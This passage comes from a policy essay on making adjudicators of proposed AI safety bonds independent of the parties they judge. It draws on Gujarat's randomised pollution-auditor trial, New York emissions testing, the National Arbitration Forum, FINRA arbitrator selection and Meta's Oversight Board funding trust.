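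Agarwal and colleagues recommend tripwires that let a more distant regulator step in, especially for large banks and in bad times. US banking law already had a tripwire that automatically restricted any lender whose capital fell below a set level. Washington Mutual stayed above that level until it closed, because reported capital was slow to reflect its bad loans. IndyMac fell below it, but an OTS official let the company backdate $18 million of capital. An automatic forfeiture rule for AI bonds would likewise depend on who measures the breach and whether that person can alter the measurement.

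## Environmental auditors in Gujarat: a randomised test

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many of the auditors who measured factories' pollution reported false figures. The factories chose and paid them, much as Enron chose and paid Andersen. In 2009, four economists and the state's pollution regulator began a two-year trial that changed how auditors were chosen and paid for about half the factories, selected at random. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that false findings of compliance fell by about 80%. The trial is the best evidence on how to correct an adjudicator's dependence on the party it judges.

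### How plants bought their audits

In 1995 farmers took the state government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering outside audits of polluting plants, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the trial. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

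The scheme had safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. This rule was stricter than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's, which requires companies to rotate audit partners but not audit firms. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. It could also cut off the water and electricity of a plant that submitted no audit.

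Judging by their prices, many auditors did not do the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost around 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use as evidence, so it barely reviewed them.

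### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The old terms continued to apply to 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers and the board made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
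- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places for a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

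In the earlier model, random assignment reduces *d* to almost zero, because a plant can't rehire a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. Back-checks raise *p*, the chance of exposure. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, there is an 89% chance that at least one is checked.

The money in the central pool came from research funds, so the trial shows how auditors behave when the plants don't pay them at all. It does not test a levy on the plants.

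### How back-checks exposed false readings

A mismatch between one audit and one back-check proves little, because a plant's pollution varies from day to day. But if auditors report honestly, the differences should go in both directions, and readings should not cluster just below a legal limit. To compare the two groups, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants still audited under the old terms, near the end of the second year. They did not warn the auditors or give the board the results.

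The readings for suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, show the method most clearly. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old terms, auditors reported readings within the limit for 93% of plants, and readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit but the back-checks didn't, which rules out two innocent explanations. If plants had cleaned their smoke only as much as the law required, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could just meet, the back-checks would have bunched there too. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. An auditor has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so many auditors probably took no sample and wrote down a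 number below the limit.

Plants knew when the auditors were coming, so some may have run their filters properly only for the visit. Even an honest audit would then find less pollution than a surprise back-check. But plants in both groups had advance notice, so this can't explain why the gap between audits and back-checks narrowed under the new terms.

### More honest reports and less pollution

The table compares the two groups at the end of the second year.

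| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check soot readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings within the limit in audits compared with back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations, all pollutants | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The main result, in the third row, is that false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors under the new terms still reported too many soot readings just below the limit, so the reform did not end false reporting.

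Audit firms reported differently when they worked under the new terms, so better auditors replacing worse ones does not fully explain the results. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of terms. Over the whole trial, firms that did so were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants under the new terms than at plants under the old ones. Comparing these firms' readings with back-checks gives an estimate in the same direction, but it is based on fewer readings and could be due to chance.

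Plants under the new terms also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, puts the cut at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

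The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because almost all the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported accurately. When the board's own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% of the time when pollution was above ten times the limit. A bond that imposes only a token forfeit for moderate breaches could likewise fail to reduce them, even with an honest adjudicator.

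The size of the cut in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. Part of the estimated cut comes from a few extremely dirty plants audited under the old terms, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine because the same plants had a history of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits.

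### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from pay, assignment or checking, though its timing gives some clues.

Auditors reported higher pollution under the new terms from the start of the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants still under the old terms. This suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Extra income alone does not seem to have made auditors honest, since audit firms that worked under both sets of terms received the extra money but still reported less honestly at the plants that hired them.

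Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked the auditor's work. An auditor whose work was back-checked would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants chose which auditor to hire. And if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, even an assigned auditor would be tempted to skip it. By this argument, the Franken amendment's plan to assign credit raters would also have needed checks on the raters' work.

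### Fixed fees without assignment in New York

Vehicle testing in New York State shows what can happen when the fee is fixed but the customer still chooses the tester. Drivers choose a private garage for their emissions test, and the state sets the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 testing stations from 2007 to 2010.

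The test fee is small compared with the repair work a loyal customer brings, which could exceed $2,000 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. A station could cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes just before the test, or by plugging the equipment into a cleaner car of the same model.

Bennett and colleagues could not observe cheating directly, so they compared the pass rates of similar cars at stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this meant that slightly more than 1% of the cars that would have failed passed instead. The pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth rival, and newly opened stations responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

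Two comparisons suggest that competition was the cause, rather than other differences between crowded and quiet areas. In the study, 442 stations tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby rivals. Competition also had a clear effect on older cars but almost none on cars from model year 2001 onwards, for which stricter test rules made it harder to hide erased codes.

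In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its testing stations, revoked 66 stations' licences and suspended 109. Competition was still associated with leniency, which fits Duflo and colleagues' argument that checks are a weak remedy as long as the party being assessed can choose its assessor. An AI safety bond would resemble New York's system more than Gujarat's reform if developers could pick any approved adjudicator at a standard fee.

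### From smoke to safety commitments

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second person could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Some questions about an AI developer are similar, such as whether a filter was running on the day of release. But two honest examiners could easily disagree about whether a risk was "material and unjustifiable", so a mismatch would be much weaker evidence of bias.

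An adjudicator would also decide far fewer cases than an auditor in Gujarat. If each ruling had a 20% chance of a back-check, an adjudicator who wrongly cleared two developers would have a 36% chance of facing at least one. With so few rulings, someone would have to re-examine all of them to deter false clearances as strongly as in Gujarat.

Random assignment needs a pool of qualified candidates who don't otherwise depend on the party being judged. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial. If only three organisations could judge a frontier AI developer and all of them sold it other services, choosing among them at random would achieve little. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that assignments in complex fields may need to last longer than a year, because an auditor needs time to learn how the client works.

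Much of the false reporting in Gujarat looks deliberate, because auditors reported readings they had probably never taken. The trial is therefore less useful for understanding unconscious bias, which could matter more when an adjudicator has to interpret a vague promise.

The audit system also had the backing of a regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could strike off a dishonest auditor or close a plant. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off power or water to about 10% of the plants. It had also made about 3% of them post a bank guarantee against their future environmental performance. Such a guarantee is close to a safety bond, but the study did not examine how well the guarantees worked. A private bond would need its own way to bar a dishonest adjudicator and make the developer accept the ruling.

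The trial's auditors had only two years to adapt. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. They reduced this risk by using back-checkers from colleges that were not allowed to audit the plants in the trial and so did not compete with the auditors for the same work.

### What Gujarat and India adopted

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board's leaders approved random assignment, set fees and independent rechecking in 2012, but the High Court did not permit the changes until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so neither auditors nor officials decide who audits which plant. Plants still pay for their audits, at a fixed price.

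Gujarat did not put the back-checks into practice. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work, but 3ie found that in 2019 officials were still reading the reports instead of sending anyone to remeasure the pollution. Nobody gave 3ie a reason, though it suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have contributed. Gujarat therefore adopted a combination that the trial never tested, and the 80% improvement may not apply to it.

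Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted widely on similar schemes, but as of 2019 they still let plants certify their own compliance. Unlike Gujarat, neither state had a court order for outside audits or an existing group of auditors to assign.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) then put random assignment into national law. Rule 13 of its Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, requires auditors to be matched to projects by "a random assignment method". But rule 3 also allows an auditor to carry out an audit "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) also reports that companies can hire auditors to check their own compliance. The rules do not specify how this fits with random assignment. If a regulator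 accepted such an audit in place of one it had assigned, companies could again choose their own auditors.

The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines and do not require back-checks. They create an agency to monitor auditors' performance, and the government can bar auditors who falsify or conceal facts. In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said the process and rules for outside audits were complete, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

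If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails if a senior officer approves and someone records the reasons. This lets the government correct an auditor who wrongly clears a plant, but it also lets officials overrule one who correctly finds a violation.

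## The National Arbitration Forum and its repeat customers

The National Arbitration Forum, a private company in Minnesota, supplied arbitrators, who are private judges with power to make binding decisions. It handled more consumer debt cases than any other US provider. Most of its cases were claims against cardholders by credit card lenders or by companies that had bought the debts. These accusers brought the Forum its business and wanted rulings against the cardholders, whereas Gujarat's factories paid their auditors and wanted to be cleared. In July 2009, three days after Minnesota's attorney general sued it for fraud, the Forum agreed to stop arbitrating consumer disputes.

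### How lenders brought their cases

The small print of lenders' card contracts sent any future dispute to the Forum instead of a court. If a lender decided that a cardholder owed money, it filed a claim there, often in a batch with many others. The Forum assigned an arbitrator, normally a lawyer or retired judge, who usually decided the case from the lender's papers alone. Either side could remove the arbitrator without giving a reason, but unlike a cardholder with one case, a lender with thousands knew how each arbitrator tended to rule.

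Lenders also controlled the Forum's income, because they chose whether to name it in their contracts and whether to file claims there. According to *The Arbitration Trap* (O'Donnell, 2007), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, the large card issuer First USA paid the Forum $5.3 million between January 1998 and November 1999. The bank won 19,618 of the 19,705 cases that the Forum's arbitrators decided over roughly the same period.

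The Forum marketed itself heavily to lenders. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Complaint* alleges that the Forum employed a vice president of "clause placement" and paid sales staff commissions for getting companies to name it in their contracts. In one sales presentation, the Forum told a financial company that customers ask what arbitration is and "then basically hand you the money". On its website, meanwhile, it told the public that it was independent and neutral.

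The complaint also alleges that the Forum had hidden financial ties to debt collectors. In 2006 it processed 214,000 consumer debt claims, and two law firms, Mann Bracken and Wolpoff & Abramson, filed 58% of them. The next year, funds run by Accretive, a New York private equity group, paid $42 million for 40% of Forthright, a new company that ran the Forum's administration and took most of its revenue. Accretive's funds also held a majority of Axiant, a debt collection agency that had taken over the two law firms' collection business. The same investors could therefore profit from the Forum's fees and from the debts its arbitrators ordered people to pay. In November 2006, before the Forthright deal, a Forum executive wrote, "I cannot overstate our concern over the Mann Bracken relationship", and proposed investing through a new fund with no public link to Accretive.

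No court ruled on these allegations. The Forum denied them, according to Ballard Spahr's *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009), and kept its other work, such as disputes over internet domain names. It said minority investors had no influence over arbitrations, as reported in the Star Tribune's *St. Louis Park firm that settles credit disputes accused of fraud*. It also pointed out that the complaint did not allege that the arbitrations themselves were unfair. The complaint did focus on the Forum's claims to be independent, so evidence of biased rulings has to come from elsewhere.

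### Which arbitrators got the cases

California was the only state that made arbitration companies publish their results. O'Donnell analysed the Forum's 33,948 California cases from January 2003 to March 2007, of which consumers had filed 118. Businesses won 93.8% of the 19,294 cases in which an arbitrator took part. Of the 148 arbitrators, 28 handled 89.5% of the cases and ruled for businesses almost 95% of the time, compared with 86% for the other 120. The busiest arbitrator, Joseph Nardulli, signed 68 rulings in one day and awarded the claimants everything they asked for, a total of $919,306.

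We would expect the gap between 95% and 86% if the Forum sent more work to arbitrators who favoured lenders. The gap could also have an innocent cause, such as the Forum sending uncontested bulk claims to fast arbitrators and disputed claims to the others.

A comparison of near-identical claims avoids this problem. *Arbitration Abuse* (2009), a report by the House Oversight Committee's majority staff, examined 230 claims that one debt buyer had filed in California. They differed only in the cardholder, the amount and the date of default. The Forum's rules let an arbitrator dismiss a claim if the cardholder had received notice of it more than 120 days after filing, and 160 of the claims were that late. Two arbitrators, Adrienne Jennings and Jonathan Krotinger, dismissed all 58 of their claims, including 48 late ones. The other three granted all 172 of theirs in full, including 112 late ones.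 The split shows that the choice of arbitrator could decide a case, but not how common either approach was, since the staff had picked these arbitrators partly for their conflicting rulings.

There is less evidence that strict arbitrators lost work. According to the majority staff, one arbitrator in Maine, who dismissed many defective claims, received no more cases there after the Forum adopted a rule that excluded him because he was not a Maine lawyer. But in O'Donnell's figures, Jennings and Krotinger handled 597 and 571 California cases, even though they ruled for businesses less often than any of the other 26 busiest arbitrators. The three who granted every claim in the House sample handled between 743 and 901. If lenders were avoiding strict arbitrators in California, they still left them with hundreds of cases.

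### Elizabeth Bartholet's one ruling for a consumer

Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor, told a Senate committee how a lender avoided her (*Testimony of Elizabeth Bartholet*, 2008). She joined the Forum's list of arbitrators in late 2001 and decided 19 credit card cases between early 2003 and February 2004, ruling for the lender in 18 and dismissing the other. In the next case, the cardholder, a lawyer, asked for a hearing and argued that the lender had charged him wrongly and damaged his credit rating. In March 2004, Bartholet ordered the lender to pay him $48,000.

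She decided four more cases that the Forum had already assigned to her. In two of them the same company was the claimant, but its ten-day deadline for striking her had passed. The Forum then assigned her 11 more of that company's cases, but she decided none of them because the company struck her from seven and withdrew the other four, keeping the right to refile them, presumably before another arbitrator.

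In the first three of these cases, the Forum told the parties that Bartholet had a "scheduling conflict", which was untrue. She says a case administrator agreed that she was probably being removed because of the one ruling, and that a Forum lawyer defended the process as fair because both sides could strike an arbitrator. She resigned in February 2005.

This is one person's account of one lender, but it shows how a party can keep a judge off its cases without anyone dismissing her. The Forum kept Bartholet on its list and went on assigning her cases, so a rule against dismissing arbitrators would not have helped her. The lender could remove her from a case with a form letter, whereas Enron had to ask Andersen to take Carl Bass off its account. Likewise, a secure place on a panel would not protect an AI bond's adjudicator if a party could keep that person off each case.

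In the earlier model, *d* was close to 1 for this lender's work, because Bartholet lost nearly all of it over a single ruling. *V* was small, because the Forum's cases provided only about 1% of her income in her busiest years. An arbitrator who lived on such fees would have found it much harder to rule as she did. The false letters also reduced *p*, because cardholders who received them had no reason to suspect that the lender was choosing its judge.

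### Why a high win rate proves little

Lenders would win most debt cases before an honest judge too, because many cardholders owed the money and many never replied to the claim. The Republican minority staff of the House Oversight Committee made this argument in *Justice or Avarice* (2009), citing figures that creditors won 96% to 99% of debt cases in the courts of major US cities. In New York City, 80% of such cases ended in a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant doesn't respond. The Forum said in response to the lawsuit that lenders won 93.8% of the time in arbitration and over 96% in court, according to American Banker's *Minnesota Files Lawsuit Against Arbitration Company*.

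The minority staff blame debt collection, not arbitration, for the harm to consumers. They point to Francis Spalding, a former law school dean who withdrew from a batch of debt cases at another provider, the American Arbitration Association, because the collector's files contained false statements and lacked proof. Cole and Blankley, in *Empirical Research on Consumer Arbitration*, add that results from claims filed by creditors can't support conclusions about consumer arbitration in general.

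These objections defeat the argument that a 94% win rate proves bias, but they don't show that the rulings were fair. Suppose that 95 of every 100 claims are valid. A careful, honest arbitrator would grant 95, and one who signs everything would grant all 100. Their win rates would differ by only five points, even though the second arbitrator would get every invalid claim wrong. The courts are not a reliable standard of accuracy either, because the minority staff's own source on New York reports that judges there routinely granted default judgments without the required proof. The courts and the Forum may have been careless in the same way.

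The Forum's defenders also cited a study by the accounting firm Ernst & Young in which consumers won 55% of the cases that reached a hearing. But the study covered only the 226 lending cases that consumers had brought over four years, when the Forum was handling tens of thousands of cases a year. Either side's win rate depends heavily on who files and why.

### Arbitrators who favour brokers get more cases

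A better test compares arbitrators who could all have heard the same case, so the strength of the claim is the same for each. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) does this for US disputes between investors and their financial advisers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, runs these arbitrations and draws a random list of arbitrators, usually ten, for each seat on a panel. Each side strikes some names and ranks the rest, and the person with the best combined rank gets the job. Arbitrators earn nothing unless the parties select them.

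Egan and colleagues measured how each arbitrator tended to rule, using 4,699 cases from 1998 to 2019. They compared the share of the claim each one awarded with what others awarded in similar cases at the same place and time. An arbitrator one standard deviation more industry-friendly than average awarded 14 percentage points less of the claim. On the median claim of $240,000, that cost the investor $33,600.

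They then looked at 536 cases for which they had the random lists. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average awards. If both sides were equally good at striking unfriendly arbitrators, leaning towards the industry should not have helped anyone get selected. Weak claims can't explain the difference, because the comparison is between people on the list for the same case.

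Brokerage firms seem to have this advantage because they know more about the arbitrators. Investors whose lawyers specialised in securities arbitration got arbitrators who typically awarded about 8 percentage points more than the arbitrators assigned to investors without a lawyer. Each side could strike any number of arbitrators from a list until 2007, when FINRA limited each side to four. The firms' advantage then fell by more than half.

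Striking can also change how arbitrators rule. In Egan and colleagues' model, arbitrators care about fairness but also want work, and they know that firms will strike anyone who seems generous to investors. Each therefore has a reason to be slightly less generous than the others, which makes the whole pool more favourable to the industry. Even a well-informed investor then has no unbiased arbitrator to choose. The model implies that selecting arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by about $60,000. About 40% of that increase comes from the change in the pool and the rest from removing the firms' advantage in striking. These figures are less certain than the 50% difference in selection, because the researchers had to infer what arbitrators would award if they did not have to compete for cases.

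Higher pay makes the problem worse in the model. Doubling arbitrators' fees would cut the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would have more reason to compete for each case. Gujarat also raised its auditors' pay, but factories there could no longer choose their auditors.

### When the recipient brings the business

Lenders brought the claims at the Forum, whereas brokerage firms are the accused in FINRA cases. In both systems the companies that kept coming back could steer cases towards sympathetic arbitrators, so the bias seems to favour repeat business whichever side it comes from. An AI bond's adjudicator could therefore lean towards finding a breach if most of its cases came from the party that receives forfeited money.

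Suppose twenty developers post bonds and all name the same compensation fund as recipient. The fund would be a party to every dispute, while most developers would appear once or twice. If the fund also chose the adjudicator, an adjudicator who cleared an innocent developer would risk losing future work. A developer that wrongly lost its bond would need somewhere to appeal, and US courts have little power to overturn an arbitrator's award.

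Paying the adjudicator a share of the forfeited money would be even worse. At 1%, the adjudicator would earn $5 million for finding a breach on a $500 million bond and nothing for finding no breach.

Giving both sides equal strikes would work best if they knew the adjudicators equally well. Egan and colleagues note that in arbitration between unions and employers, where both sides are well informed, competition for work pushes arbitrators towards the middle. A dispute between a large developer and a national treasury might be similar. But if the money went to people harmed by a model, they would probably never have been in such a dispute before, and the developer would have the same advantage in information as the brokerage firms.

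Lenders could choose the Forum because they wrote the contracts and cardholders had little choice but to accept them. A developer that posts a bond voluntarily would write the terms, or could at least refuse bad ones, so it is unlikely to accept an adjudicator the recipient controls. The danger of wrongful forfeiture is greater if a law makes bonds compulsory, particularly if the government that appoints the adjudicator also keeps the forfeited money.

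## Meta's Oversight Board and its prepaid trust

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays a panel of outside experts, the Oversight Board, to rule on whether it was right to remove a post or leave it up. The board often rules against Meta. Lenders paid the National Arbitration Forum as they filed claims and could take their business away at any time. Meta instead pays years ahead into a trust and can't take the money back. An AI developer could fund a bond's adjudicator the same way.

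### Money that Meta cannot withdraw

Meta, then called Facebook, set up the trust in Delaware in October 2019. Delaware allows "purpose trusts", which serve a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Business Law Today (2019) notes that the creator of such a trust can divide the duties among several trustees. The trust owns a company that employs the Board's staff and holds its members' contracts, so neither the staff nor the members work for Meta.

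Facebook initially put $130 million into the trust, enough to fund the Board for six years, according to Lawfare. In 2022 Meta promised another $150 million, which the Oversight Board said the trust could use only to fund, manage and oversee the Board. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for the next three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

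Under the trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2026), Meta cannot revoke the trust. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer serve its purpose, they and Meta choose free-expression organisations to receive the remaining money. Meta would therefore not get its money back by closing the Board.

Money already in the trust does not count towards *V* in the earlier model. Suppose an adjudicator costs $20 million a year and starts with $120 million. A ruling against the developer in the first year can't affect the adjudicator's budget until the seventh. By the start of the fifth year, only $40 million is left, so the same ruling could endanger a payment the adjudicator will need in two years. Prepayment removes the adjudicator's dependence on the developer only if the money lasts until the adjudicator's work is finished. That is possible for a bond with a fixed term, but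 the Board has no end date.

### Who chooses the members and trustees

Facebook chose four co-chairs, then worked with them to recruit the other members. Facebook's *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020) introduced the first members, who together had lived in more than 27 countries.

Meta no longer has a formal role in choosing members. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), a committee of members proposes candidates, the whole Board votes on them, and the trustees appoint or reject those who win a majority. Members serve three-year terms, for nine years at most. The trustees can remove a member during a term only for breaking the code of conduct, not for a decision about content. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) reports that people consulted on the draft charter worried that Facebook would have the power to remove members. The final charter gave that power to the trust.

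Members have less protection when a term ends. Under the bylaws, a member's term renews automatically if they have fulfilled their contract. But the trust agreement, which overrides the bylaws, allows the managers of the Board's company, with the trustees' consent, to decide not to keep a member for another term. The trustees are themselves the managers, so their consent is not much of a check.

The Board's staff normally assign each case at random to a panel of five members, and the Board does not publish their names. Meta therefore can't keep a strict member off its cases the way one lender kept Elizabeth Bartholet off its own.

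Meta has more power over the trustees. It appoints between three and six individual trustees and names their chair. Each receives $200,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, and the chair receives $220,000. The original agreement, Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), gave most trustees five-year terms and let Facebook make them resign without cause during a six-month window around the end of each term. Under the current agreement, the first term is two years and later terms are three. Meta can make a trustee resign without cause in the last six months of any term and in the opening months of each renewed term.

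A trustee who wants another three-year term has at least $600,000 at stake. The trustees are not allowed to review cases or interfere in rulings, but they help approve the Board's budget and decide who joins it. Even if a developer could not influence a bond's adjudicator directly, it might still be able to pressure the people who appoint and fund the adjudicator.

### Binding rulings and optional advice

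Users can appeal to the Board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear. Its ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law, and Meta has seven days to comply. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to within 60 days but can refuse.

A 2023 case about Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, shows the difference. He had threatened political opponents with violence in a Facebook video, which Meta had left up as newsworthy. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. In response, Cambodia's government barred the Board's members from the country and said it would expel Facebook's representative. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but declined to suspend the accounts. The ruling had already damaged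 Meta's relations with the government, and a suspension would probably have damaged them further.

Meta can also leave the Board's recommendations unmet for years. After reviewing Meta's handling of Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked the company to develop a way to measure how well its election work performs and to share the results. In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta still published figures on activity, such as the number of accounts removed, but none on whether the work was effective.

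Meta accepts many of the Board's recommendations. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 that Meta had responded to by December 2025. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the Board made between 2020 and 2025. This percentage counts a minor change to a help page the same as an expensive change to enforcement. The Board could also raise it by recommending things Meta was already willing to do.

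### Why overturning Meta does not prove independence

The Board's overturn rate, which its defenders often cite, depends on which cases come up, just like the Forum's win rates. Users appeal only when they disagree with Meta. Under the bylaws, Meta should refer cases that are "significant and difficult", with strong arguments on both sides. A committee of Board members then selects cases for reasons such as their importance and value as precedents.

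Suppose users appeal 100,000 of Meta's decisions, and 5,000 of those decisions were wrong. If the committee picks 50 cases and Meta was wrong in 40 of them, an accurate Board will overturn 80% of the decisions it reviews, even though Meta was right in 95% of the appealed cases. A timid Board could reach the same 80% by choosing mistakes that cost Meta nothing to correct.

When Meta admits a mistake and reverses its decision, the Board can still publish a short "summary decision" on the case. If these count as overturned decisions, they raise the overturn rate without showing whether the Board would rule against Meta's wishes.

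Comparing similar cases with different costs to Meta, or rulings made just before and after a funding decision, would reveal more than the overall rate.

### What Meta still controls

Meta decides much of what the Board can hear. The bylaws exclude private messages, WhatsApp, Marketplace posts, spam and decisions about intellectual property, unless Meta decides otherwise. They list appeals over advertisements, groups and whole profiles only as future possibilities, although Meta can refer other kinds of content. Meta can amend the rules on users' appeals if it consults the Board and the trustees consent. It needs the support of two-thirds of the Board's members to remove a power that the section on Meta's obligations already gives them.

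Meta also supplies most of the evidence. It must give the Board the post, the post's moderation history and the reasons for Meta's decision. The Board can ask for more, such as how many people saw the post, but Meta can decline if it decides the information is not reasonably required, is not technically feasible to provide or raises legal, privacy or safety concerns. A developer with the same right could withhold the internal records that would prove a breach of its bond.

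Meta has less control over what the Board publishes. It has about three days to check a decision for personal information and cannot otherwise change its substance. Some evaluators of AI developers, by contrast, face contractual limits on what they may publish.

After a ruling, Meta must look for identical posts in a similar context, but it decides whether it has the technical capacity to act on them. So a ruling can affect one post or thousands, depending partly on Meta's assessment.

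Control over future funding is the most important power Meta has kept. The trustees can recommend a further payment, but the trust agreement leaves the decision to Meta's "sole and absolute discretion". The only further payment the agreement requires from Meta is for the managers' insurance premiums, if the trust runs short.

### The funding dispute of 2026

Meta used this power in 2026. In April, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs. An earlier Platformer article, *The Oversight Board prepares to shrink*, had covered plans for a smaller organisation. Sources also told Platformer that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions, which would reduce the Board's influence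 even if its budget stayed the same.

The cuts may have had little to do with particular rulings. Platformer linked them to the cost of Meta's AI infrastructure and a shift from human to automated moderation. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) placed them in a year when Meta had dismantled much of its moderation system. Even a cut made for ordinary business reasons, though, reminds a judge that the payer controls its budget.

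On May 28 the Board announced that Meta had agreed to fund it through 2028. Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, said in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the "top-up" would go into the irrevocable trust and that Meta would keep referring difficult cases. The Board did not disclose the amount, though MediaPost put it at $13 million, less than half of one year's funding under the 2024 commitment. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* cites a source who said that Meta had paid only half of a smaller instalment for 2028 while talks continued. Meta told Engadget that "nothing has changed".

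The talks also covered whether the Board could work for other companies. Platformer described one option in which the trust would break with Meta and create a new body to serve other technology platforms. More clients would make the Board less dependent on any one of them. The trust's purpose mentioned only Facebook's content policies in 2019 but now covers "one or more online platforms". But Meta can stop paying the Board, and it can also make the remaining money harder to use elsewhere, because the trustees need its consent to form a new company or move money to another trust.

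### A shield for Meta or a check on it

Critics have long argued that the Board protects Meta more than it restrains the company. In 2020 a group of academics, journalists and campaigners launched a rival "Real Facebook Oversight Board" because they thought the official one was too slow and too narrow. Critics say the Board lets Meta tell governments that it already has independent oversight, while the Board spends its time on individual posts and has no binding say over the algorithms or advertising that shape what billions of people see. Meta's control over what the Board can review supports this criticism.

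The Board's defenders include Carozza, who praised Meta for supporting a level of public scrutiny that other companies "have not yet embraced", and Turner, who wrote for Meta that the Board is an industry-leading model. Both have an interest in saying so, but Engadget reports that a former OpenAI researcher also cited the Board as an example of the independent governance that the AI industry needs.

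The Board's behaviour after the May funding announcement is better evidence of independence than praise from either side. About a week later, MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reported that the Board had raised "serious questions" about due process in Meta's account bans. In another 2026 case, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician that contained hate speech against refugees.

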